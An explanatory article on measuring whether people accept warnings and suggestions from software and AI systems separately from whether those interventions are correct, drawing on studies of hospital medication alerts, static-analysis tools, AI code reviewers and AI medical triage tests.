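# Measuring whether people accept an AI's interventions, separately from whether the AI is right

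## How correctness and acceptance are measured

An intervention is a warning, correction, suggestion, question or interruption that a computer system presents to someone who did not ask for it. For example, hospital prescribing software warns a doctor that a dose looks too high, a web browser interrupts someone who is about to open a suspicious site, a code-review tool comments on a line that may be faulty, and an AI writing assistant proposes a different opening paragraph. An intervention policy is the rule that decides when the system intervenes, what it presents and in what form. Engineers may write that rule by hand, or the system may learn it from data.

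Acceptance is the easiest thing to count about an intervention, but it doesn't show whether the person should have accepted. People ignore correct warnings and obey wrong ones, so acceptance and correctness need separate evidence. Researchers can measure acceptance from the record of what the person did next. They have to get evidence of correctness from another source: a reviewer who reads the patient's chart, a later outcome, or an experimenter who decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

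### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each intervention shown to a person is either correct or incorrect, and the person either accepts it (acts on it as proposed) or overrides it (dismisses it or proceeds against it). This gives four outcomes, and a letter stands for the number of cases in each.

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | a | b |
| **Incorrect** | c | d |

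Outcome c is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong intervention. Outcome d is normally an appropriate override, meaning one that a reviewer with the facts judges to have been right. A separate count, m, covers cases that needed an intervention but got none from the system. These cases have no cell in the table because the system displayed nothing.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precision: share of shown interventions that are correct | (a + b) / (a + b + c + d) |
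| Recall: share of cases needing an intervention in which the system made one | (a + b) / (a + b + m) |
| Acceptance rate | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) |
| Override rate | (b + d) / (a + b + c + d) |
| Conditional acceptance of correct interventions | a / (a + b) |
| Conditional acceptance of incorrect interventions | c / (c + d) |
| Appropriate share of overrides | d / (b + d) |

Medicine calls precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". Both describe the system alone, and would be the same if nobody read a single alert. Acceptance and override rates mix the quality of the system with the behaviour of the people using it:

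acceptance rate = precision × (conditional acceptance of correct interventions) + (1 − precision) × (conditional acceptance of incorrect interventions)

An acceptance rate can go up because more of the interventions are correct, because people have become more willing to accept the correct ones, or because people have stopped checking and accept the wrong ones too. A manager cannot tell which of these happened from the rate alone.

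Filling in the table for a real system requires a slow review of records. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, did this for 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged each alert against the patient's condition. They found that physicians had accepted 13 correct alerts and overridden 15, and had accepted 8 incorrect alerts and overridden 340. In the other 6 cases, the reviewers could not judge the response. Precision was 7.3% and the override rate was 92.9%, and most of the overrides were right. The override rate alone doesn't show that physicians were distinguishing correct alerts from incorrect ones. They accepted 46% of the correct alerts and only about 2% of the incorrect ones, though they still overrode more than half of the correct ones.

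These percentages do not describe the whole hospital, because the researchers chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode. The 28 correct alerts are also a small sample. The reviewers disagreed a good deal before reaching a consensus. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47 for whether the alert was right and 0.28 for whether the physician was right.

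### Dismissing, ignoring, accepting and undoing

People respond to an intervention in at least four ways. They dismiss it (actively reject it), ignore it (perhaps without having seen it), accept it, or accept it and later undo the change. Researchers sort these responses into the table's two columns differently, so an override rate means little unless the reader knows how they were sorted.

Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million alerts in primary care at a New York City health system. Clinicians saw between six and seven alerts per visit and took action on 14.65% of them. Acknowledging, deferring and dismissing an alert all counted as no action. The other 85% therefore can't all be read as rejections, since a doctor who put off a vaccination reminder until the next visit was counted the same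 way as one who thought the reminder was wrong.

Missing replies are a bigger problem in software development, where developers don't have to answer comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Of the conversations that an AI agent began, 85–87% ended after its first comment. The developer may have fixed the problem without replying, judged the comment wrong or never read it. The researchers therefore checked the code, and counted a conversation as leading to a change only if the change addressed a comment and survived into the merged version. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. These rates measure only acceptance. Nobody judged which of the unadopted suggestions were correct, so the gap could reflect worse suggestions,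 less trust in AI, or both.

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, measured correctness and acceptance separately. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-review system with a precision of 75.0%, based on people checking its comments. The paper also reports an "Outdated Rate", the percentage of comments seen by developers where the flagged lines later changed. This rate was 26.7% for Go code. If both figures described the same comments, developers would have acted on at most 36% of the correct ones. The true overlap is uncertain because precision covers all generated comments, while the Outdated Rate covers only those developers saw, and a developer can change a flagged line for reasons unrelated to the comment.

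Acceptance figures can be distorted most when the log misses a later reversal. In the Seoul hospital, physicians sometimes withdrew a prescription after an alert, which the log recorded as an acceptance, and then ordered the same thing again for the same patient. Park and colleagues reclassified these cases as overrides if the repeat order came within 48 hours. On review, at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted in their sample turned out to be overrides. An earlier study by the same group, which relied on the log, had put the override rate at 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the later study. Undone acceptances don't explain the whole difference, because the later study picked frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had changed its drug database in between.

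### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose that two hospitals each show clinicians 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct, and that clinicians in each override 900.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 80 | 10 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Incorrect alerts accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Incorrect alerts overridden | 880 | 810 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
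| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate share of overrides | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Conditional acceptance, correct | 80% | 10% |
| Conditional acceptance, incorrect | 2.2% | 10% |

The usual indicators are identical at the two hospitals, and an auditor would find the great majority of overrides justified at both. But the first hospital catches 80 of its 100 real problems, and the second catches 10. Clinicians at the second hospital accept correct and incorrect alerts at the same rate, so their choices are no better than chance.

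The share of overrides that are appropriate differs between the two hospitals by far less than the harm would suggest, because almost any pattern of overriding looks good when most alerts are wrong. If clinicians at a third hospital accepted 100 alerts, all of them wrong, and overrode all 100 correct ones, 800 of their 900 overrides (88.9%) would still be appropriate. That is the lowest share possible with 10% precision and a 90% override rate. Conditional acceptance avoids this problem because it divides by the number of correct alerts and the number of incorrect alerts separately.

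Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes to either. The first quantity, d′, combines the two conditional rates into one number, z(H) − z(F), where H is the acceptance rate for correct interventions, F is the rate for incorrect ones, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first hospital has a d′ of about 2.85, and the second has a d′ of zero.

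A recent classroom experiment shows how an overall acceptance rate can mislead. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 86% and 41%. The requirement made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones (d′ rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3), but it lowered overall acceptance from 73% to about 64%. A product team watching only overall acceptance would have concluded that the requirement made the assistant less useful. The small rise for sound suggestions was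 not statistically significant, but the fall for flawed ones was large and appeared in all four types of flawed suggestion.

Conditional acceptance is hard to interpret when a person already holds the view that the system proposes, because accepting it doesn't show how they treat advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, therefore isolated the cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's advice, about a third of the total. Their ten datasets held more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. In those cases of disagreement, people mostly kept their own judgement, adopting correct advice only 34% of the time and resisting incorrect advice 80% of the time.

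In the classroom result, by contrast, people were too willing to accept. So were programmers in a test where they judged AI-written postconditions, which are statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that participants recognised 73.9% of the correct statements as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. The results probably differ because people in the disagreement cases had their own answer to defend, while the programmers had not yet formed a view. Conditional rates taken over disagreements are also not directly comparable with those taken over everything shown, because they measure different things.

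### What research on hospital alerts reports

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than most, largely because of alert fatigue, the reduced attention to alerts that researchers attribute to their number or irrelevance. Even there, measures of conditional acceptance are rare. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians. Only one review gave an explicit criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reported alert quantity, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Seven reported precision and six recall. Three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Individual studies may well have recorded more than the reviews passed on, but the reviews contain far more information about how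 often clinicians override alerts than about whether they were right to do so.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs interact. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The proportion of inappropriate overrides varied more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that variation may come from auditors applying different standards, but an override rate still can't replace a judgement of whether the overrides were appropriate.

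Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a pre-established baseline, after controlling for other factors that affect how clinicians engage with alerts. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or an override. The baseline is the useful part of the proposal because a high override rate on a single day could equally reflect fatigue or bad alerts, whereas a decline in appropriate responses over months under the same alerts is harder to attribute to the alerts. Ray and colleagues present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs validation.

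The rate of appropriate responses pools the two diagonal cells of the table, (a + d) / (a + b + c + d). Like any pooled figure, it mostly reflects responses to wrong alerts when most alerts are wrong. The first hospital scores 96% and the second 82%, while a hospital whose clinicians override every alert without reading it scores 90%. If clinicians at the first hospital began overriding every alert, its score would fall by only 6 points, even though the number of problems caught would fall from 80 to none. If those at the second did the same, its score would improve. Researchers would see the drop immediately if they tracked responses to correct alerts separately.

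### Interventions that were needed and never made

All the figures so far are based on interventions that somebody saw or could have seen. Recall also depends on m, the cases in which the system should have intervened and did not, and these appear in neither the acceptance logs nor the system's output. Sun and colleagues say they put precision ahead of recall at ByteDance partly because many software defects come to light only after long use, and finding them all by hand would take enormous effort.

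The practical approach is to start from cases whose right answer is already known. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for mistakes in published research papers. To estimate its precision, people examined 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, of which the checker found 60.0%. It caught two thirds of the planted errors in formulas but little more than half of those in cross-references, so a recall estimate of this kind holds only for the mix of errors the researchers planted.

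A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, applied the same idea to medical emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how a team at its medical school wrote 60 patient scenarios and had three physicians decide how urgent each one was. The team gave the service each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance, which produced 960 answers. The answers ranged from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In cases the physicians classed as emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. This under-triage rate is the complement of recall, as *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) explains for a similar test, so recall was about 48%.

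An acceptance log would not show this failure. A patient who reads "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and waits until the next day has followed the advice, so the log would record a satisfied user. Searching the records for low-confidence answers might not find the misses either. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots assigned high confidence to their answers for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

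The 52% figure covers only two conditions, however. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), 33 of 64 answers about those conditions under-triaged the case. Of the 33, 28 were about asthma attacks and 5 were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. None of the 128 answers about four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) under-triaged the case, so the rate across all six conditions is 17%. The supplement also reports how often the service showed a banner directing users to a suicide crisis line, which is closer to a pure intervention. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people who described active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 25 of 128 answers in the less severe scenarios.

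OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to the medical news site Pulse. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested a version of that objection on six other models, using the four scenarios behind the 52%. With the original prompt, which required a single-letter verdict, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer in prose and 21% if they had to choose a letter. All the prose "misses" advised seeing a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom returned or a reading came back high, but the scorers had to put them in the 24–48 hour category. These models were different from the one in ChatGPT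 Health, so the result does not rule out under-triage by that service. The physician who audited the answers also doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency, and without that label most of the 33 misses would disappear.

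## The view that an ignored intervention has failed even if it was correct

Measuring acceptance and correctness separately doesn't settle which of them an intervention policy should aim for. Many engineers who build tools for other programmers hold that an intervention nobody acts on has failed, even if it was correct. Suppose a tool points out a real bug, and the programmer reads the message and ships the code anyway. The bug still reaches users, and the programmer has lost a minute and may have less patience with the next message. The same reasoning applies to correct medical advice that clinicians ignore, as some have in Kenyan clinics.

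The view also has practical appeal because a team can change a message's wording, its timing and the choice of checks to run, then measure acceptance to see whether people respond to those changes. A team that looks only at correctness can be satisfied with true findings that nobody reads.

### Google's "effective false positives"

The clearest statement of this view comes from Google, where engineers built Tricorder, a platform that shows programmers the results of static analysis. Static analysis tools look for faults in source code without running it, and researchers usually call a report a false positive if the fault isn't real. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) instead counts any finding as an "effective false positive" if the developers who saw it took no positive action.

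| Finding | Developer's response | False positive in the usual sense | Effective false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fixes the code | No | No |
| Correct | Takes no action | No | Yes |
| Incorrect | Changes the code anyway | Yes | No |
| Incorrect | Takes no action | Yes | Yes |

The definitions disagree about correct findings that developers ignore and incorrect findings that they act on. A later book chapter by Google gives an example of an incorrect finding that helps. One check flags a Java command that looks up a value in a table, in case the programmer meant to look up a key. If the programmer did mean the value, the finding is incorrect, but switching to a command with a more explicit name can still make the code clearer.

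The usual false-positive rate is 100% minus precision. The effective false-positive rate is the override rate, counting ignored findings as overrides, so it doesn't depend on whether the findings are correct.

Google uses effective false positives to decide which checks to keep. A check that stops code from compiling must produce none, while one that comments during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the codebase, must stay below 10%. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. To enforce the limit, the Tricorder team compares how often people click "Not useful" on a finding with how often reviewers click "Please fix". If an analyser's "Not useful" ratio passes 10%, the team disables it until its author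 improves it.

These clicks don't capture every effective false positive, because a finding that a developer ignores without clicking anything fits the definition but doesn't add to the "Not useful" count. In January 2018 people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times, so just under 5% of the clicks were negative. Google's chapter also puts the overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%, which suggests that the figure comes from clicks. Yet *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system was already generating about 93,000 results a day in 2015, so most findings probably drew no click. Developers may have fixed these without clicking, or ignored them. If they ignored many, the rate under Google's own definition could be well above 5%.

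One of Google's best arguments for the view comes from a check that was always right, which flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported the check as wrong because the number of placeholders in the code matched the number of arguments. But the function recognises only the placeholder %s, and the developer had used a different one. The team rewrote the message to state this, and the complaints stopped. If the team had measured only correctness, the check would have had a perfect score before and after the rewrite, and they would have had no reason to change the message. For another analyser, the *Tricorder* paper attributes 75% of the bug reports to misread wording.

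Other correct findings are too minor to be worth fixing. In May 2009 hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java code. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues conclude that many warnings identified real bugs, but that a significant fraction were not important enough to fix. Changing code that already works can also introduce a new bug.

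### Fix rates at Facebook

Facebook's engineers had a similar experience with Infer, a static analysis tool that looks for memory errors and other causes of crashes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Infer at first ran nightly on all of the company's Android code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20–30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers acted on almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The team then set Infer to comment on each code change during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same false-positive rate.

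Developers gave two explanations. A report about old code forced them to drop the problem they were working on and recall another one, whereas at review they were already thinking about the code. The nightly reports also often reached people to whom the issue wasn't very relevant, and the person who had caused it might even have left the company.

The comparison is not tightly controlled, because the nightly list had only twenty to thirty issues and the two deployments reported different bugs. The nightly list covered code already in the codebase, while the review comments by default covered only issues that the new change introduced. Bugs that survive in working code tend to matter less. When Google surveyed its developers, they called 74% of the issues caught at compile time real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Some of Facebook's increase may therefore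 be due to more important bugs as well as better timing. Still, a team that judged Infer by its false-positive rate would have seen no difference between a deployment where developers fixed almost nothing and one where they fixed most of what it reported.

Distefano and colleagues track the action rate (the share of reports that lead to action) and the bugs that the tool missed but someone later observed. They make no claims about the rate of true positives, because judging every report in constantly changing code would take people an enormous amount of time. Tracking the misses guards against a tool that reaches a high action rate by reporting only the easiest bugs. For Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser, they give an action rate above 80% and about 11 observed misses.

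They didn't demand the same action rate everywhere. Developers fixed only about half of Infer's reports of concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, but they said they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to debug. If every unfixed report counts as an effective false positive, the concurrency checks had a rate of 50%, five times Google's limit. The successful deployment at review, with a rate of up to 30%, would also have exceeded that limit. A fixed threshold makes little sense across bugs of very different severity, even for people who judge reports by whether they lead to fixes.

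### OpenAI's code reviewer

The same concern for developers' attention shaped an AI reviewer that OpenAI described in December 2025. The reviewer uses the company's Codex models and automatically checks every pull request (a proposed code change) inside OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave up a modest amount of recall for higher precision. They argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer and so lose its protection. They also wrote a formula that weighs the benefit of a correct finding against the effort of checking it and the burden of false alarms.

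The team can adjust the balance between precision and recall by telling the model to report only the most critical and certain faults, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between. The two don't always trade off, since giving the model access to the whole codebase and letting it run the code improved both. For the automated checks they use when training models to write code, Trębacz and colleagues instead favor recall, accepting oversensitive checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. The argument for precision depends on a person having to read each comment, so it doesn't apply during training, when nobody reads them.

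The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests and 52.7% of comments overall. By Google's definition, nearly half of all comments were effective false positives. But more than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 52.7% because developers don't react to every comment, but some may have welcomed comments they didn't act on.

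Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for AI-written and human-written code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on both, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes may differ. The rates are weak evidence for this. The reviewer might make more mistakes on AI-written code, or the people responsible for that code might handle comments less carefully. The reviewer might also miss more bugs in AI-written code without changing either rate. In a separate test on bugs that people had already identified, it found a smaller share of those in AI-written code.

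The same post warns that overreliance is a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Trębacz said that people had already begun to rely on the reviewer instead of checking code themselves. This problem differs from accepting a wrong comment because there is no comment to accept, so no acceptance rate can reveal it. Giving up recall makes the problem worse, because a reviewer that withholds its less certain findings lets more bugs through without comment, which makes a clean review weaker evidence that the code is sound.

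### When companies call acceptance "precision"

OpenAI also had experienced engineers rate the reviewer's comments for correctness and importance, according to its September 2025 announcement. These ratings don't depend on whether the code's authors acted on the comments. Some other companies have used acceptance as a proxy for correctness.

OpenHands, which makes AI coding agents, counted ignored suggestions as failures when it measured a review bot that it ran on one of its own projects for six months. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, define the bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that ended up in the code, as judged by a language model. By the usual definitions, this is an acceptance rate. If developers adopted ten wrong suggestions and rejected ten right ones, the bot would score 50%, and this score would equal the share of correct suggestions only by coincidence.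 The bot would also score 50% if developers adopted the ten right suggestions and rejected the ten wrong ones.

OpenHands also counts a pull request with no suggestions as having perfect precision. If precision is averaged over pull requests, a bot that never commented would score 100%. A bot that commented on only half of the pull requests, with developers adopting half of its suggestions on each of those, would score 75%.

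The company's "recall" has a similar problem. Wang and Smith define it as the share of incorporated suggestions that came from the bot, with the rest coming from human reviewers. A bug that neither the bot nor the reviewers noticed isn't counted, and the bot's recall would rise if the reviewers became less thorough. OpenHands does have some separate evidence of quality. After it introduced the bot, static analysis tools found less complexity and fewer potential security vulnerabilities in the code, and test coverage rose by nearly 25%. But these measures cover the whole codebase and don't show which suggestions were right.

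OpenHands also offers a feature that has a coding agent fix whatever the automated reviewers flag and resubmit the code until every check passes. When a team uses it, a high incorporation rate may mean only that the agent reliably carries out the reviewers' suggestions, so the rate can no longer be taken as evidence that developers judged the comments worth acting on.

At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, 52% of the bugs flagged by the company's AI reviewer at launch had been resolved when the code was merged. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, takes this as "indicating the rest were false positives". Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, measures the success of AI comments mainly by a "code resolution rate", which it describes as similar to precision. A comment succeeds if the author later changes the line it was attached to.

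Different ways of counting acceptance can rank the same products differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 open-source Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread resolved. Zhao instead used a language model to judge whether the merged code addressed each comment.

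| Reviewer | Thread marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Addressed in the merged code (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot leads in one analysis, and Cursor leads by a wide margin in its own company's analysis. The two analyses covered different projects, so the counting method may not explain the whole difference. But if resolution rates estimated correctness well, Copilot's comments would have to be mostly right in one set of projects and mostly wrong in the other.

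### Whether developers' choices can stand in for correctness

The main objection to the view is that a developer may ignore a real bug or make a needless change. Counting effective false positives would then make a good check look worse and a bad one look better. Defenders can reply that developers know their own code best. An outside judge may not know which oddities are deliberate, which faults will never occur in practice or which repairs are not worth the risk.

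Developers' explanations give the reply some support. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had answered an AI comment but nobody had marked the thread as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was intentional. For example, one AI reviewer flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that the delay was intentional. Core developers, the most active fifth of contributors in each project, gave 81 of these 112 explanations. In another 67 discussions, the developer said that the suggestion was wrong. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also supports the reply, since 32% of developers linked incorrect AI comments to a lack of unwritten knowledge about the project.

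But the same discussions show that an unresolved comment is not necessarily a false positive. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion but not closed the thread, and in 25 the developer thought it had merit but put it off. Together these make up 30% of the sample, about twice the share in which developers called the suggestion incorrect. The sample includes only comments that received a reply, as 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments did. Why developers ignored the rest is unknown.

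Developers can also misjudge comments on their own code, as Google's developers did every time they complained about the formatting check. Trębacz said in her talk that several times she had thought a comment on her code was wrong, and only learned it was right after an hour of digging. She also said that experienced engineers hired to evaluate comments found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. The developer who wrote the code is probably the better judge given enough time, but most won't spend an hour on a comment that looks wrong.

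Comparing code authors by experience doesn't show how far to trust their choices either. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that project newcomers addressed 16% of AI comments on their code, while the most experienced contributors addressed 3.3%. The experienced contributors may have been better at recognising bad advice, or their code may have had fewer faults. Newcomers may also have accepted too many comments. All three explanations fit the rates, and only checking the comments could distinguish between them.

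A tool team also needs to find out whether a check is right, because a low fix rate doesn't show what to change. A correct check with a confusing message needs a clearer one, a correct check that arrives too late needs to run earlier, and a check that is usually wrong needs to be removed. Google's engineers saved the formatting check because they looked into the complaints and found that the analysis was right.

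Errors in the other direction are easier to miss, because a change to the code looks like success. Programmers who judged AI-written postconditions recognised only about half of the incorrect ones, so developers probably adopt some mistaken comments too. Even when a comment is right, the change that follows may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. If the developer reformats the flagged line, the review tool marks the comment as outdated, though the function behaves as before. A later change might reject negative numbers but still accept zero.

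Alenezi tested a measure of this kind, similar to Atlassian's, on artificial revision histories containing 441 such concerns. The measure counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. The histories came from small Python programs built for the test, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects.

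## The view that each acceptance or override must be judged right or wrong

Researchers who audit hospital alerts generally don't count an override as a failure until someone has judged whether the clinician was right. A doctor may override an allergy warning because the patient has taken the drug safely for years, or because the doctor no longer reads allergy warnings, and the log entry is the same in both cases. That is how the two imaginary hospitals described earlier could have the same override rate. On this view, an intervention policy should get people to accept correct interventions and override incorrect ones, and a team can check this only by examining individual cases.

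At the emergency department in Seoul, Park and colleagues found that 14 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted were correct (7.7%), as were 14 of the 200 logged as overridden (7.0%). The logged response was almost unrelated to whether the alert was correct.

A log can also miss good responses. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed an alert that urged primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. The alert appeared as soon as they opened the patient's chart, and the reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Yet in the randomised trial of the alert, doctors who saw it ordered what it recommended in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see it. Some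 of them probably overrode the alert and then ordered what it recommended without using the alert. Doctors also accepted some orders unintentionally. Four patients told their doctors about a wrong order from the alert, including one who had noticed an unfamiliar drug on a visit summary.

### Sorting alerts and responses

In 2012 Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and colleagues published a framework for judging such cases, which HealthExec's *JAMIA* summarises. Reviewers decide whether each alert was appropriate for the patient and whether the clinician responded appropriately. The two answers put the case into one of four categories, which match outcomes a, b, c and d defined earlier.

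| | Clinician follows the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert appropriate** | Success | Non-adherence |
| **Alert inappropriate** | Unintended adverse consequence | Justifiable override |

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, and an alert warns that the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the patient once had a life-threatening reaction, cancelling the order is a success and going ahead is non-adherence. If the "allergy" was an upset stomach recorded in the wrong field, going ahead is a justifiable override and cancelling is an unintended adverse consequence, because the patient might get a less effective antibiotic for no reason. McCoy and colleagues also had reviewers consider whether the alert called for a response at all, and how urgently, so a doctor who reasonably waits for a blood test isn't automatically at fault.

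Reviewers usually write criteria for each type of alert, using clinical guidelines, published research and their own experience. They then read the patient's chart and apply the criteria. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two pharmacists did this independently for 2,448 overridden alerts. They looked at whether the patient had taken the drug before, what reaction had followed, and whether the drug was meant only to keep a dying patient comfortable. If discussion didn't settle a disagreement, a third reviewer stepped in.

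A patient's chart is better evidence of whether an override was right than the reason the doctor selected for it. Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In the studies they covered, reviewers accepted such reasons if they fitted the criteria and the chart. But physicians at an Alabama hospital told Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, because they expect the alert to be wrong. A careful reviewer therefore looks for evidence that the monitoring took place. In the Boston units, 18 of 41 orders that triggered a dose alert came with an instruction to withhold the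 drug if, for example, the patient's blood pressure fell. The reviewers judged 43.9% of the dose overrides appropriate, which is also 18 of 41, so they may have relied on that instruction.

### Recording a decision before and after advice

Laboratory researchers can avoid much of this chart reading by choosing cases with known answers. Their simplest measures still resemble a raw acceptance rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale. The overview notes that these measure how much people rely on advice, and that it is harder to measure whether they should have relied on it.

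Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for this. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Like Berger and colleagues, the researchers look only at cases where the first answer differed from the advice. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to correct advice) / (cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct)

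relative self-reliance = (cases where the person kept a correct answer against incorrect advice) / (cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was incorrect)

Suppose a woman judges whether each of 20 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. She gets 12 right on her own, and the AI gets 14 right. They agree on 10 reviews, 8 of them correctly. Of the 10 on which they disagree, the AI is right about 6 and she is right about 4. After seeing the advice, she switches to the AI's answer on 3 of the 6 it got right and 1 of the 4 it got wrong, so she keeps 3 of her 4 correct answers. Her relative AI reliance is 3/6, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%.

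If the researchers had recorded only her final answers, she would have appeared to accept 11 of the 14 correct pieces of advice (79%) and 3 of the 6 incorrect ones (50%). Reviews on which she already agreed with the AI inflate both figures. Her final score is 14 out of 20, the same as the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so her reliance falls just short.

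Prescribing alerts have this before-and-after structure. The doctor's order is the first answer, the alert flags it, and the doctor then keeps or changes it. So a chart audit that covers both accepted and overridden alerts gives the same two rates. In the Seoul sample, relative AI reliance was 46% and relative self-reliance was about 98%.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who judged 16 hotel reviews each. The researchers chose equal numbers of reviews that the AI had judged correctly and incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it most.

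| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
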